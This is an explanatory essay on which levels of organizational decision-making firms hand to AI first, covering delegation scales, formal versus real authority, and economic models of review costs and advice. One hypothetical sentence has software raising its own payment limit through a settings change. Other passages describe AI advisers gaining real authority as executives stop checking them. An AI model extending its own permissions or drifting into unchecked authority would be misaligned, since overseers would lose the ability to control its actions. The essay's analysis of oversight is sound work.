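# Which levels of organizational decision-making are handed to AI first

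## Levels of decision, degrees of delegation and the two proposed orders

Companies, government agencies and other organizations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions, or to make them outright. They use both software that does one narrow job, such as checking invoices, and general-purpose language models, which answer questions and draft documents. Researchers in management, economics and AI safety disagree about which decisions will go to AI first. Some expect it to take over routine decisions and then move up to higher levels, while others expect it to start at the top, as an adviser to executives. The order matters for control because owners, voters and courts steer an organization mostly through the people who make its decisions.

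In one week at a hypothetical kitchen appliance firm, the accounts department approves an $1,800 invoice for packaging, a division head sets next year's budget for the repair department, and the board votes to buy a competitor. AI plays some part in all three decisions. Software matches the invoice to a purchase order and releases the payment. A language model drafts the budget, and the division head changes two lines and signs it. The chief executive asks a chatbot about the competitor's weaknesses, then recommends the purchase to the board.

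AI clearly decided the invoice, but as far as anyone can tell, it only advised on the purchase. The budget is harder to classify. The division head signed it, but whether she made the decision depends on whether she could have told a bad draft from a good one, and nobody can tell that from the signed page.

### Level and structure

The usual names for the levels come from Robert Anthony. Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, divided business planning and control into three processes. Strategic planning means deciding on changes in the organization's objectives, in the resources used to reach them, and in the policies that govern those resources. Examples are buying a subsidiary and choosing which markets to serve. Management control means making sure that managers obtain and use resources effectively and efficiently to pursue objectives already set. The annual budget is the standard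 example. Anthony called the lowest process technical control, and in a book the following year operational control. It covers specific tasks such as reordering stock, processing orders and running the payroll. Decisions in the three processes are called strategic, managerial and operational, respectively.

Anthony thought the levels differed in kind. At the technical level, an inventory system can issue an order from its formulas alone, so the system "makes the decisions". A management control system at most assists the people who act, because a budget works by persuading and motivating them, and people do not respond to targets the way a furnace responds to a thermostat. No formula gives the right amount for a firm to spend on its legal department, either. For these reasons, Anthony dismissed the forecast that computers would make middle management obsolete.

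However, part of this conclusion is true by definition. Anthony's 1964 article limits technical control, the lowest level, to activities for which someone can work out, at least roughly, the best relationship between inputs and outputs. An activity that resists calculation therefore falls outside that level, whoever performs it. Under this definition, the prediction that computers will take over the lowest level first can hardly fail. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a study of language models as aids to managers, still defines the lowest level in a similar way. It uses three levels, calls the middle one "tactical", and describes operational decisions as "routine, short-term, and structured".

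Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, had classified decisions differently in 1960, without regard to rank. He called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and people have worked out a definite procedure for it. He called it nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, consequential and has no ready method, so whoever faces it must rely on general intelligence. Simon meant these as the two ends of a continuum.

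Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, crossed Simon's line with Anthony's levels. They renamed programmed and nonprogrammed decisions "structured" and "unstructured", because the older words suggested that the difference had to do with computers rather than with the problem itself. Some of their examples:

| | Operational | Managerial | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
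| Structured | Reordering high-volume parts; choosing the discount and warehouse for an order | Comparing engineered costs with the budget; short-term forecasting | Mix of tankers and pipelines for an oil company; factory location |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines in a workshop | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Mergers and acquisitions; new products |

A decision is fully structured when a rule covers every phase: noticing a problem, devising possible answers, and picking one. Reordering parts qualifies in simple cases. When stock falls below a set point, a formula gives the quantity and the order goes out. Gorry and Morton put a semi-structured class between the two rows, for decisions in which one or two of the phases lack a rule.

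The top right cell includes the question of whether an oil company should move its product in large tankers, small tankers or pipelines. This is a strategic decision, but Gorry and Morton expected a simulation model to determine the final answer because the economics of the system dominate it. They knew of no good automatic method for deciding which job should go on which machine on a shop floor, an operational decision that foremen made every day. A computer of 1971 was thus closer to settling the strategic question than the operational one, so the level of a decision does not by itself determine whether a machine can make it.

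The level of a decision may still help predict whether people will let a machine make it. A wrong reorder wastes a little storage space, while a wrong fleet ties up capital for decades, so an oil company's board would presumably want to approve the fleet however good the model was. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, makes the general point that organizations may delegate routine and reversible actions broadly and require stronger authorization for costly ones. Stakes tend to rise with the level of the decision, and the expectation that AI will gain authority from the bottom up rests on this at least as much as on which decisions are easy for computers.

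Decisions also move between the rows over time. Gorry and Morton recall that reordering stock was once a skilled job for a well-paid middle manager, until a formula for the order quantity did better on average for standard items. The decision was operational both before and after the change, even though the person who lost it was a manager. The number of managers a firm lets go is therefore weak evidence of whether it has handed over managerial decisions.

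Gorry and Morton believed that nobody could build computer support for an unstructured decision without first modeling how the manager made it, which meant long sessions between analyst and manager. Language models have largely removed that requirement. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, says they appeal to firms because they work across functions without much engineering for each one, sorting incoming cases, proposing options, condensing long documents and letting a manager argue through the alternatives. The chief executive in the example needed no model of how acquisitions work before typing a question. Whether or not the answers are good, AI can now be used for unstructured strategic decisions without anyone structuring them first, and the idea of AI entering at the top depends on this.

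### From advice to authority

The degree of delegation also varies. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave engineers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage heavily, lightly or not at all.

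In the appliance firm, software handles all four steps for the invoice: it reads the document, compares it with the purchase order, approves it and sends the money. For the acquisition, the chatbot gathers and analyzes information, and perhaps proposes a price if the chief executive asks for one, but the board votes on the deal and lawyers sign it.

Advice is AI output that a person can accept or reject before it takes effect. Delegated authority is permission for an AI system to put a decision into effect without a person approving that decision. Even if the system does all the choosing, such as by recommending a single price with no alternatives, its output is still advice as long as someone has to approve it.

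Recent work on AI agents, systems that take a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal, distinguishes degrees of delegation more finely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. At the low end the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for subtasks. Near the top the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. At the top the user is an observer, who can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead ranks agents by what an organization allows them to do, which may be much less than they are able to do. At the second level the agent supports decisions with advice, at the third it acts under supervision, and at the fifth it holds operational authority within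 limits the organization has set beforehand.

The supervised level in that scheme covers both advice and authority. It includes agents that wait for a person's approval, which are only giving advice, however much of the work they have done. It also includes agents that act without approval, provided that someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. An agent that pays an invoice and leaves a day to cancel the payment, for example, already has a little authority.

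Authority also attaches to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* lists proposing, recommending, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping, reassigning and escalating as separate permissions, and treats changing an authorization rule as another action that requires authority. If the firm lets its software pay any invoice under $5,000, the software has delegated authority over an operational decision. A small change in a settings menu could also let the software raise its own limit to $50,000. That would give it authority over a managerial decision, because setting such limits is part of how a firm controls its resources.

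Such schemes describe permissions better than they predict behavior. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate automated systems, agree with a critic of such models that the models may not describe what operators do in complex workplaces. For example, a firm may record that a person approves every budget without recording how that person does it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes that gap by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal control of the board of directors but often lack real control. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often approve their divisions' proposed projects with little scrutiny. At each step, the person with the right to decide could say no but knows less than the person making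 the proposal.

Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without the information, time or will to reject it. It can be reasonable, since a superior who knows little about a project and broadly shares her subordinate's aims may do better by accepting his proposal than by guessing at an alternative. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downward, and a manager who must clear two hundred AI recommendations in a morning faces both.

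The two definitions do not require the subordinate to be human. Park argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even though managers still give final approval. For example, a chief executive who asks which of three competitors to buy may never hear about a fourth, or about the case for buying none.

Some of that real authority may belong to the company that built the model. Park tested language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, changing the circumstances to see whether the models would switch their recommendations. For one model, Park could compare versions from before and after alignment, the training by which a developer steers a model toward values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified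 a change. A firm using a commercial model can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo that training. The experiment shows a limit on the advice, but it did not measure how much managers follow that advice.

Delegated authority is easy to identify because logs and permission settings record whether a payment or an order went out without approval. Real authority, such as who in effect decided the repair department's budget, leaves no such record. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reasonably treats a person's approval as substantive only when that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. An observer could check whether each of these conditions holds for the division head.

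The rate at which people reject recommendations is a limited guide to how carefully they review them, because a manager who accepts 99 out of 100 may be rubber-stamping or may have an excellent adviser. The time spent on reviews is more informative. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and the structure of firms, proposes measuring how many decisions each supervisor handles and how long each review takes. The most direct test would be to mix some flawed drafts in with good ones and count how many the manager catches.

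Much existing measurement does not separate advice from authority. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scoring system for firms' use of AI, measures the fraction of a firm's recurring "operational and strategic decisions [that] are AI recommended or fully automated". This counts invoices together with acquisitions, and suggestions together with completed payments. Firms get a middling score if AI recommends 10–30% of decisions and people approve them, and the highest score if they have fully automated more than 55%. The scale has no answer that fits a firm whose managers take AI advice on nearly everything but automate nothing.

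### The orders as testable claims

According to the bottom-up order, organizations first give AI the authority to make operational decisions without approval, and later extend that authority to managerial and strategic decisions. It would be wrong if many organizations let AI commit them to budgets, hires or acquisitions while people still approved routine payments and stock orders. A single company with an AI system on its board would not be enough to disprove it. The later extension also might not happen, since AI could gain wide authority over operational decisions and go decades without gaining it over managerial or strategic ones.

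The bottom-up order may hold only because operational decisions are more often structured, rather than because they sit at a lower level. According to Gorry and Morton, almost all work on management information systems by 1971 had gone into decisions that were both structured and operational, so its success cannot show which of the two made the difference. If firms hand structured strategic decisions such as factory location to AI while people keep unstructured operational ones, then structure, rather than level, determines what is delegated.

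The advice-first order holds that AI changes strategic decisions, by advising the people who make them, before it has much authority over lower-level decisions. Heavy use of chatbots by executives would not establish this, because executives can consult a chatbot every day and still decide as they would have without it. Evidence that they do so would count against the claim, as would evidence that organizations had already delegated operational decisions widely to AI by the time their executives began asking it for advice.

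If AI is defined broadly, that second finding has already been made. The inventory systems that Anthony described were issuing orders from formulas in 1964, about six decades before executives could ask a chatbot about an acquisition. The advice-first order is worth discussing only as a claim that the newer general-purpose models, and the agents built on them, influenced strategy before firms trusted them to pay bills. Anyone offering evidence for either order has to specify which software it covers.

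A third possibility is that the managerial level goes first. A middle manager costs more than a clerk, and a bad staffing plan does less damage than a bad acquisition, so replacing middle managers may save the most for the risk involved. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) derive conditions under which middle-management jobs become especially vulnerable to automation. Their model finds the arrangement with the lowest risk-adjusted cost for an organization, assuming that the cost of AI rises no faster with skill than the cost of people does. They do not present the result as a forecast. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* predicts that each manager will at first supervise more people and that firms will need fewer managers, but that this trend will level off if the time each remaining decision takes does not fall.

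Both papers are mainly about jobs, and the reordering example is a reason not to infer from changes in jobs which decisions AI now makes. A firm that halves its middle managers may have given their decisions to AI or to the managers who stayed. Evidence for a managerial-first order of delegation would have to come from organizations where AI sets budgets, schedules or performance ratings without human approval while people still approve routine operational decisions. If the middle managers disappear but people still make those choices, only the job losses follow a managerial-first order.

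The bottom-up and advice-first orders, by contrast, are compatible. In the appliance firm, AI might begin to shape the chief executive's thinking about acquisitions in one year, be allowed to pay small invoices the next, and be allowed to set departmental budgets five years later. Its influence would begin at the top, while its authority to act would expand upward from routine decisions. Someone who counted every use of AI in a decision would report that the firm started with strategy, and someone who counted only decisions that took effect without approval would report that it started with invoices, even if they agreed on every event.

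The two processes can also reinforce each other. AI advice to a busy executive can turn into real authority, without anyone delegating it, when the executive stops checking the advice. Executives also decide how much authority AI gets at lower levels, so its influence over strategy can widen its authority over operations, for example when a chief executive asks a chatbot which approvals the firm could do without.

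## What economic models predict

Economic models of AI in organizations are mostly about when a firm gains more by letting AI act and when it gains more by taking AI's advice. They don't predict dates, and most of them reduce a firm to two or three people. They are still useful because they show which assumptions lead to the bottom-up order and which lead to the advice-first order, and a simple calculation can produce both orders at once.

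### When a human check pays for itself

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the appliance firm's software makes a mistake on 2% of invoices, and each mistake costs $50. Mistakes then cost the firm an average of $1 per invoice. A clerk who reviews every invoice catches half of them, which saves $0.50 per invoice but costs $4 in wages, so the firm drops the review. On 100,000 invoices a year, it saves $400,000 in wages and loses an extra $50,000 to mistakes.

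Suppose AI picks a company for a firm to buy. A bad purchase costs $500 million, and the AI picks badly 30% of the time, so the expected loss without a review is $150 million. A review by directors and outside advisers costs $200,000 and catches a third of the bad picks, which reduces the expected loss by $50 million. The firm would therefore keep the review even if it cost a hundred times as much.

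AI can still be valuable as an adviser when the board chooses the target itself. Advice that lowers the board's chance of a bad purchase by one percentage point is worth $5 million. A company that compares costs with prevented errors in both cases would therefore give AI authority over invoices and an advisory role in acquisitions.

In general, a review is worth its cost when the loss per error, multiplied by the AI's error rate and by the share of errors the review catches, exceeds that cost. The same rule can be used to calculate the error rate below which the firm should stop reviewing. The table also includes a hypothetical managerial decision, setting the repair department's budget.

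| Decision | Loss per error | Share of errors a review catches | Cost of a review | Error rate below which the firm drops the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | $50 | 1/2 | $4 | 16% |
| Department budget | $100,000 | 2/5 | $800 | 2% |
| Acquisition | $500 million | 1/3 | $200,000 | 0.12% |

If AI became steadily more accurate at handling invoices, budgets and acquisitions, the firm would stop reviewing its decisions from the bottom up, first on invoices, then on budgets and finally on acquisitions. The firm might never stop reviewing acquisitions, because the AI would have to choose badly less than once in about 800 purchases, and no firm buys enough companies to check that. By contrast, the firm can measure the error rate on invoices in a week.

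*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) reaches a related result with a formal model: people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. In the invoice example, the clerk improved the decisions, but by less than $4 each.

This result assumes, among other things, that operational mistakes do little damage. Choosing which valve to open at a chemical plant is also an operational decision, but a mistake there could do serious damage, so a plant would keep a check on software that did the job. The result also assumes that the average loss per error stays at $50 after the clerk has gone. A dishonest supplier who learns that nobody reads the invoices can send false ones until somebody notices. If the average loss rose to $400 per error, the clerk would be worth rehiring.

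The price of a review can also change. The firm could have the clerk check only invoices above $5,000, or have a second AI system check all of them for a few cents each. The firm would keep a review that caught half the errors for less than $0.50, although with the second AI system no person would check the invoices.

At the top, the result depends on the quality of the reviewers. Directors who cannot tell a good target from a bad one catch nothing, and the $200,000 spent on review is wasted. Reviewers can also block good purchases. If they blocked one in ten, and each was worth $1 billion to the firm, the review would cost an average of $70 million in lost deals and save only $50 million. The $5 million figure for advice depends just as much on quality, since advice that made a bad purchase one percentage point more likely would cost the firm the same amount.

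### How an adviser gains real authority

The board in this example might keep its review for decades and still lose control of acquisitions. Aghion and Tirole show how this can happen, using a model in which a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one would do so much damage that neither person would pick blindly. Each then tries to find out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

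If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favorite and she accepts it, because her alternative is to do nothing. If both fail, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the project with probability (1−E)e, where E is the boss's probability of success and e is the subordinate's. This probability measures his real authority.

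If an AI adviser takes the subordinate's place and can evaluate the options 90% of the time, then e = 0.9. When the chief executive evaluates the options herself in 60% of decisions, the adviser's real authority is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If other duties reduce her share to 20%, the adviser's real authority doubles to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, with no change to the organization chart or the AI.

This works only if the two sides' interests are close enough. In the model, the subordinate's favorite project earns the boss a fraction α of what her own favorite would earn, and α is above zero, so following him beats doing nothing. If his favorites lost her money on average, she would ignore him and he would have no real authority. With AI, the boss has the harder problem of estimating α herself. She may trust a system whose advice is sound wherever she can check it, even though she doesn't know how it performs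 elsewhere.

A boss without information of her own can sometimes still influence a decision. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant of their model in which some of the plausible projects would lose her money. She can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules those projects out. A board could do the same with an acquisition recommended by an AI, if it can verify the evidence.

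How much the boss studies her options also depends on how good the adviser is. In the model, she keeps studying until the value of a little more effort, (1−αe)B, equals its marginal cost, where B is what her favorite project would earn. She studies more when the stakes are high (a larger B), and less when the adviser is well informed (a higher e) or shares her aims (a higher α).

If α = 0.8 and, for simplicity, the boss's best choice of effort is E = 1−αe, then an adviser with e = 0.5 faces a boss with E = 0.6 and has real authority of 0.20. If the adviser improved to e = 0.9 and the boss studied as much as before, the adviser's real authority would rise to 0.36. But the boss cuts back to E = 0.28, so it rises to 0.65. More than half of the increase comes from the boss studying less.

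Aghion and Tirole also expect a boss to give up the formal right to make decisions that matter little to her or on which she trusts the subordinate. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, while leaving manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to the divisions. This resembles the bottom-up order, with division managers in the place of AI.

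However, the main reasons for delegating in these models apply to people, not software. A subordinate works harder on proposals that nobody can overrule, and he may accept lower pay in return for more say. Without these motives, a boss in the model never gains by giving up her right to overrule, since she uses it only when she knows enough to disagree. The cost of the approval step itself can still make her give it up, as with the $4 invoice review.

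Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when they know nobody will interfere. An executive swamped by AI recommendations, however, loses control without getting that benefit. Gans (2017), in slides titled *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, raises the possibility that human judgment gets worse as one person oversees more kinds of situations, so that real authority passes to the machine through inattention.

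### Why a firm may withhold authority from a better AI

On this account, better AI should end up with more control, whether formal or informal. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) finds an exception. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm in which an employee and an AI system both look for the best option, and the firm must choose which has the final say. The AI sometimes finds the firm's best option, at no cost, and otherwise reports nothing. The employee has to work to learn about the options, and prefers one that is somewhat worse for the firm.

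If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee does less and may, in the paper's phrase, "fall asleep at the wheel". As an invented example, suppose the best option is worth $100,000 to the firm, the employee's favorite is worth $90,000, and the AI finds the best option 80% of the time. An employee with the final say then learns about the options 84% of the time, compared with only 20% for one who can be overruled.

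With the AI in charge, the firm gets an average of $83,600, of which the employee contributes $3,600. With the employee in charge, it gets $88,400, because the employee is usually prepared and the AI fills most of the gaps. The firm should leave the employee in charge, even though the AI would earn more working alone ($80,000) than the employee would ($75,600).

The exception disappears when the AI is accurate enough. If it found the best option 95% of the time, it would earn at least $95,000 on average, more than the employee's favorite option is ever worth. Athey and colleagues show that the firm should always give the AI authority once its success rate reaches the employee's α, which is 90% here. Below that point, whether the firm should do so depends on how strongly the employee's effort responds.

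In their model, a firm that puts AI in charge may prefer a less reliable system than it could get, because employees stay alert when the AI often fails. A firm that leaves the employee in charge may want an AI biased toward options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid needing it. Few firms would buy a worse product on purpose, but concern about employees' effort could lead them to hide the AI's recommendation until the employee has recorded a view. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organizations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs.

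This depends on how much the employee's effort adds and how far the employee's aims differ from the firm's, not on the level of the decision. One of the paper's two examples is a hiring manager who may want to discriminate by race or gender. Hiring is a managerial decision, so a firm that trusted its clerks more than its managers could have reason to give AI authority over hiring first.

Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, gives another reason to withhold authority from AI, which is that advice alone may be enough. The paper is a thought experiment about an AI that sets a firm's strategy. It starts from what Gans calls a caricature, in which AI does best where data are plentiful and people do best where decisions call for judgment. The AI can either control a decision or recommend a choice to the manager responsible, who follows the recommendation with some probability. Control adds most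 when managers would otherwise ignore the advice.

Gans compares two decisions at a manufacturing firm. In supply chain planning, managers follow the AI's advice 85% of the time and a human strategist's 70%, because the AI can show its analysis of past data. In deciding whether to enter a new market, they follow the AI's advice 40% of the time and the strategist's 80%.

The gain from replacing advice with control has two parts in this example. One comes from getting the decision itself right, and the other from making it fit the firm's other decisions. In the supply chain case, an AI strategist gains 22% of the decision's own value and 15% of the value of coordination, while a human strategist gains 19% and 30%. The human therefore has more to gain from control if coordination is worth more than a fifth of the decision's own value. In the market entry case, the AI gains 46% and 60%, while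 the human gains 32% and 20%. (The paper prints 16% in place of 32%, a slip in arithmetic that does not affect the comparison.)

A large gain from giving AI control is not a sufficient reason to do so. In this example, the AI's judgment about market entry is also less reliable than the human's, so the firm would do better to put the human in charge. Gans concludes that giving AI formal control helps most when data are neither scarce nor abundant. When data are scarce, the AI has little to offer, and when they are abundant, managers will follow its advice anyway. A retailer would leave market entry to people advised by AI, give AI formal authority over the choice of production technology under human oversight, and have AI only advise on inventory, where people would keep formal control for accountability.

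For inventory, this is the opposite of what the invoice example suggests. The models differ because approval costs nothing in Gans's model. A real firm has to pay managers to review inventory recommendations, so if they accept nearly all of them, the firm has a reason to drop the approval step. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI would already have most of the real authority, and dropping the step would only make that authority formal.

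The rates at which managers follow advice are assumptions, and Gans concedes that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people may be unfounded. A language model's convincing arguments might persuade managers to enter a new market even though nobody can check its reasoning against past data. AI could then greatly influence strategy without formal authority, as in the advice-first order.

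### AI as worker and as solver

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model of how firms divide up knowledge. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who handle routine problems, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with the problems workers cannot handle. Problem difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and a worker with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of problems alone. If each request for help takes a solver half as long as a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support five such workers.

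In this economy, AI consists of any number of identical software agents with a fixed level of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs call the AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. They call it autonomous if it can do both jobs, and non-autonomous if it can advise workers but not do their work.

| Kind of AI | Effect on people's jobs | Who gains |
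|---|---|---|
| Basic, autonomous | Some workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable; the least knowledgeable lose unless the AI is near the top of the workers' range |
| Advanced, autonomous | Some solvers become workers | Both the most and the least knowledgeable |
| Advice-only | The least knowledgeable workers turn to AI for help | The least knowledgeable gain most; the most knowledgeable do worse than under autonomous AI |

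Basic autonomous AI competes with people for routine work. The best problem solvers switch to helping AI workers, which leaves the remaining human workers with less knowledgeable help. Advanced autonomous AI gives the least knowledgeable workers cheap expert help, and the most knowledgeable people can still use it for routine work. In both cases, people who know about as much as the AI lose, because it can replace them exactly.

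Advice-only AI is best for the least knowledgeable workers, since it helps them without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower than with autonomous AI, because some computing power that could do routine work sits idle. Ide and Talamàs present this as a tradeoff for regulators between output and equality. The lost output also matters for competition between societies, as well as between firms.

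The model's two layers separate problems by difficulty, not by strategic importance. Every solved problem produces one unit of output, regardless of difficulty. At the appliance firm, an $1,800 invoice with an obscure tax problem would go up to a solver, even though it is an operational decision. A solver resembles a senior specialist more than a director. The results that basic AI does routine work and advanced AI works as a solver therefore do not predict whether AI will make strategic decisions.

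The model shows how AI could enter the upper layer first, as an adviser, without anyone choosing that order. If AI cannot act, for technical or legal reasons, it can do only the solver's job, which is to give advice. If engineers or lawmakers later remove that limit, AI can also do the workers' jobs.

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), a later paper, replaces the single ladder of knowledge with two kinds of difficulty. AI is better than people at handling one and worse at the other. AI tries each problem first and refers its failures to a person. Suppose AI solves 60 problems out of 100 and refers the other 40, of which people can solve 10. If AI improves and solves 20 more, none of which people could solve, it refers only 20. People still solve 10 of those, so they solve twice as many problems per hour. If AI had instead learned to solve only five more, all of which people could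 solve, people would solve 5 of the 35 referred to them, and their success rate would fall from 25% to 14%.

In that model, better AI can raise human wages while people work on fewer and fewer problems. In practice, it may also weaken human oversight, because people who see only the problems the AI couldn't solve don't see the ones it solved wrongly without detecting the error. Such errors can't occur in the model, where the AI always finds out whether it has succeeded.

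*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that AI produces wrong answers that look right to anyone without expertise in the subject, so the firm has a person check every task the AI completes. The paper compares AI at the worker level with AI at the expert level. At each level, it also compares automation, in which AI performs the task, with augmentation, in which AI helps a person perform it.

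Worker-level automation leads the firm to hire fewer but more knowledgeable junior staff. These juniors have to know at least as much as the AI to check its work, and they send fewer questions to expensive experts. The other three arrangements have the opposite effect. Worker-level augmentation extends what juniors can do, so the firm can hire less knowledgeable ones. At the expert level, AI either answers juniors' questions before they reach a human expert or helps the experts answer faster, and both lower the firm's cost of helping juniors.

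Automation can save labor in this model even when AI makes many mistakes, because people catch every error before it does any harm. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, checking a task takes half as long as doing it, and redoing a failed task takes 80% as long. For AI of modest ability, automation then saves labor as long as fewer than 62.5% of the AI's answers are wrong.

That result depends on the rule that a person checks everything the AI produces. Xu and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that a mistake can cost far more than the task is worth, for example by damaging the firm's reputation. This is reasonable for legal advice, but much less so for $50 invoice errors, where checking costs more than it saves. If firms stopped checking, they would lose one reason to hire juniors who know as much as the AI. Because a person approves all of its work, the AI in this model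 only gives advice.

### Where the models agree and disagree

Together, the models suggest that firms will give AI formal authority over operational decisions before strategic ones. A firm has most reason to let AI act without approval when errors cost the firm little and human attention adds little, which is more often true of operational decisions. The models also suggest that AI will influence top-level decisions early. Even slightly better advice on an acquisition can be worth millions, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy executive with a good adviser gives up real authority without formally delegating it.

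The models are least informative about the managerial level. The 2% threshold for budgets in the table is based on invented numbers, and a firm that could easily correct a bad budget mid-year might stop reviewing budgets much sooner. Athey and colleagues' hiring example suggests that distrust of managers could also speed up delegation at this level.

The models make different predictions about what happens as AI improves. The review-cost arithmetic predicts that firms will remove one approval after another, while Gans expects formal control to matter less as managers come to trust AI's advice. In Athey and colleagues' model, a firm may withhold authority from an improving AI for some time, then hand it over all at once. These predictions differ most where managers already accept almost every recommendation. If firms remove the approval step there, the review-cost arithmetic is the better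 predictor. If they keep it for years, accountability probably matters more to them than the cost of reviewing.

The models also differ on how many senior people a firm will need. Xu and colleagues predict that as AI improves, the number of workers per expert will fall at first and rise only later. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* predicts that each manager will supervise more people from the start. Both could be right, because answering hard questions as an expert is a different job from coordinating staff as a manager. But if Xu and colleagues are right, a firm that cuts its senior staff early risks having too few experts.

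Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI does when it does not know the answer. In the models of Athey and colleagues and of Ide and Talamàs, it reports nothing or passes the problem on, so people know when they are needed. If it gives a confident wrong answer instead, as Xu and colleagues assume, someone has to know enough to notice. Such people may become harder to find as AI improves. Bastani and Cachon (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that keeping human checkers vigilant can also become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. In the invented table, reviewers catch a constant share of errors. If that share falls as errors become rarer, then at every level a review stops being worth its cost sooner than the table implies.

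## What earlier computers took over in management

Companies began handing decisions to computers in the 1950s, and the results are a partial test of these models. They also test the forecasts several researchers made at the time about which managers' decisions computers would take over and by when.

### Two forecasts

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, in *Management in the 1980's* (1958), predicted that computers would shrink middle management and return power to the top of the firm. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, explained the reasoning behind such forecasts. Middle managers mostly carried information between top managers and the people running daily operations. If computers carried it instead, top managers could bypass the middle and take back decisions they had delegated. Most of the remaining middle managers would move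 down to the operational level as their jobs became routine, while a few would rise, leaving an organization chart shaped like an hourglass.

Leavitt and Whisler expected some groups of managers to change more than others. They thought the effect would depend on how easily a firm could measure a group's results, how much economic pressure it faced, and how readily people accepted the programming of their jobs (Crowston and Malone, 1987, *Information Technology and Work Organization*).

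Simon went further in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. He predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years", so before 1985, it would be technically possible for machines to replace people in every function of an organization, including the nonprogrammed decisions at the top.

But Simon distinguished what machines could do from what firms would use them for. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) highlights his argument from comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. If computers made investment decisions a hundred times as fast as executives but handled employee grievances only ten times as fast, Simon concluded, firms would give the investment decisions to computers and leave the grievances to executives. This comparison doesn't depend on a decision's rank,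 so a machine could take over a strategic decision before a managerial one.

Leavitt and Whisler expected a small group of top managers to control more than before, while Simon thought machines would soon be able to do the top managers' work as well.

### What had changed by the late 1960s

The first large surveys found that computers were used mainly for work at the lowest levels of organizations. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965) reports a survey of 800 US companies, 80% of which had computers. Of the companies using computers, 99% used them for accounting, 74% for inventory control and 58% for production planning. Only 33% used them for business forecasting, and fewer than 25% for choosing locations.

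Factory location is a structured strategic decision in Gorry and Morton's grid, so lack of structure cannot be the only reason that firms had rarely used computers for it. Firms choose a factory site far less often than they run a payroll, which gave them less reason to pay for a program. However, the survey counted any use, including programs that only produced figures for a person to consider.

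Leavitt revisited his own forecast in 1967 with Klahr, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They concluded that computers had changed many routine jobs at lower levels but had hardly affected the jobs of top managers. The effect on middle managers was unclear, though they had certainly "not been swept away". Firms were collecting more information centrally, but it was less clear that they were also centralizing decisions. Klahr and Leavitt were well placed to observe these changes, but they relied on judgment rather than a count.

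Klahr and Leavitt also explained why routine work gathers at the bottom. New problems, such as whether to expand a factory, often enter an organization at the top in a vague form. Top managers work out what the problem is, turn part of it into a recurring task, and pass that task down to people who define it more exactly. By the time the task reaches the lowest level, it may be so well specified that a program can do it. On this account, work is more structured at lower levels because top managers spend much of their time turning unstructured problems into structured ones for others.

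Klahr and Leavitt believed the next advance would come from heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb to search for good answers when no formula gives the best one. They expected these programs to reach upper management eventually, but saw a serious obstacle. At the top, finding the problem was often harder than solving it, and a program worked only on the problem it was given, while a good manager notices things that nobody asked him to look for. Even a workshop scheduling program might miss the apparently irrational things that a good foreman attends to.

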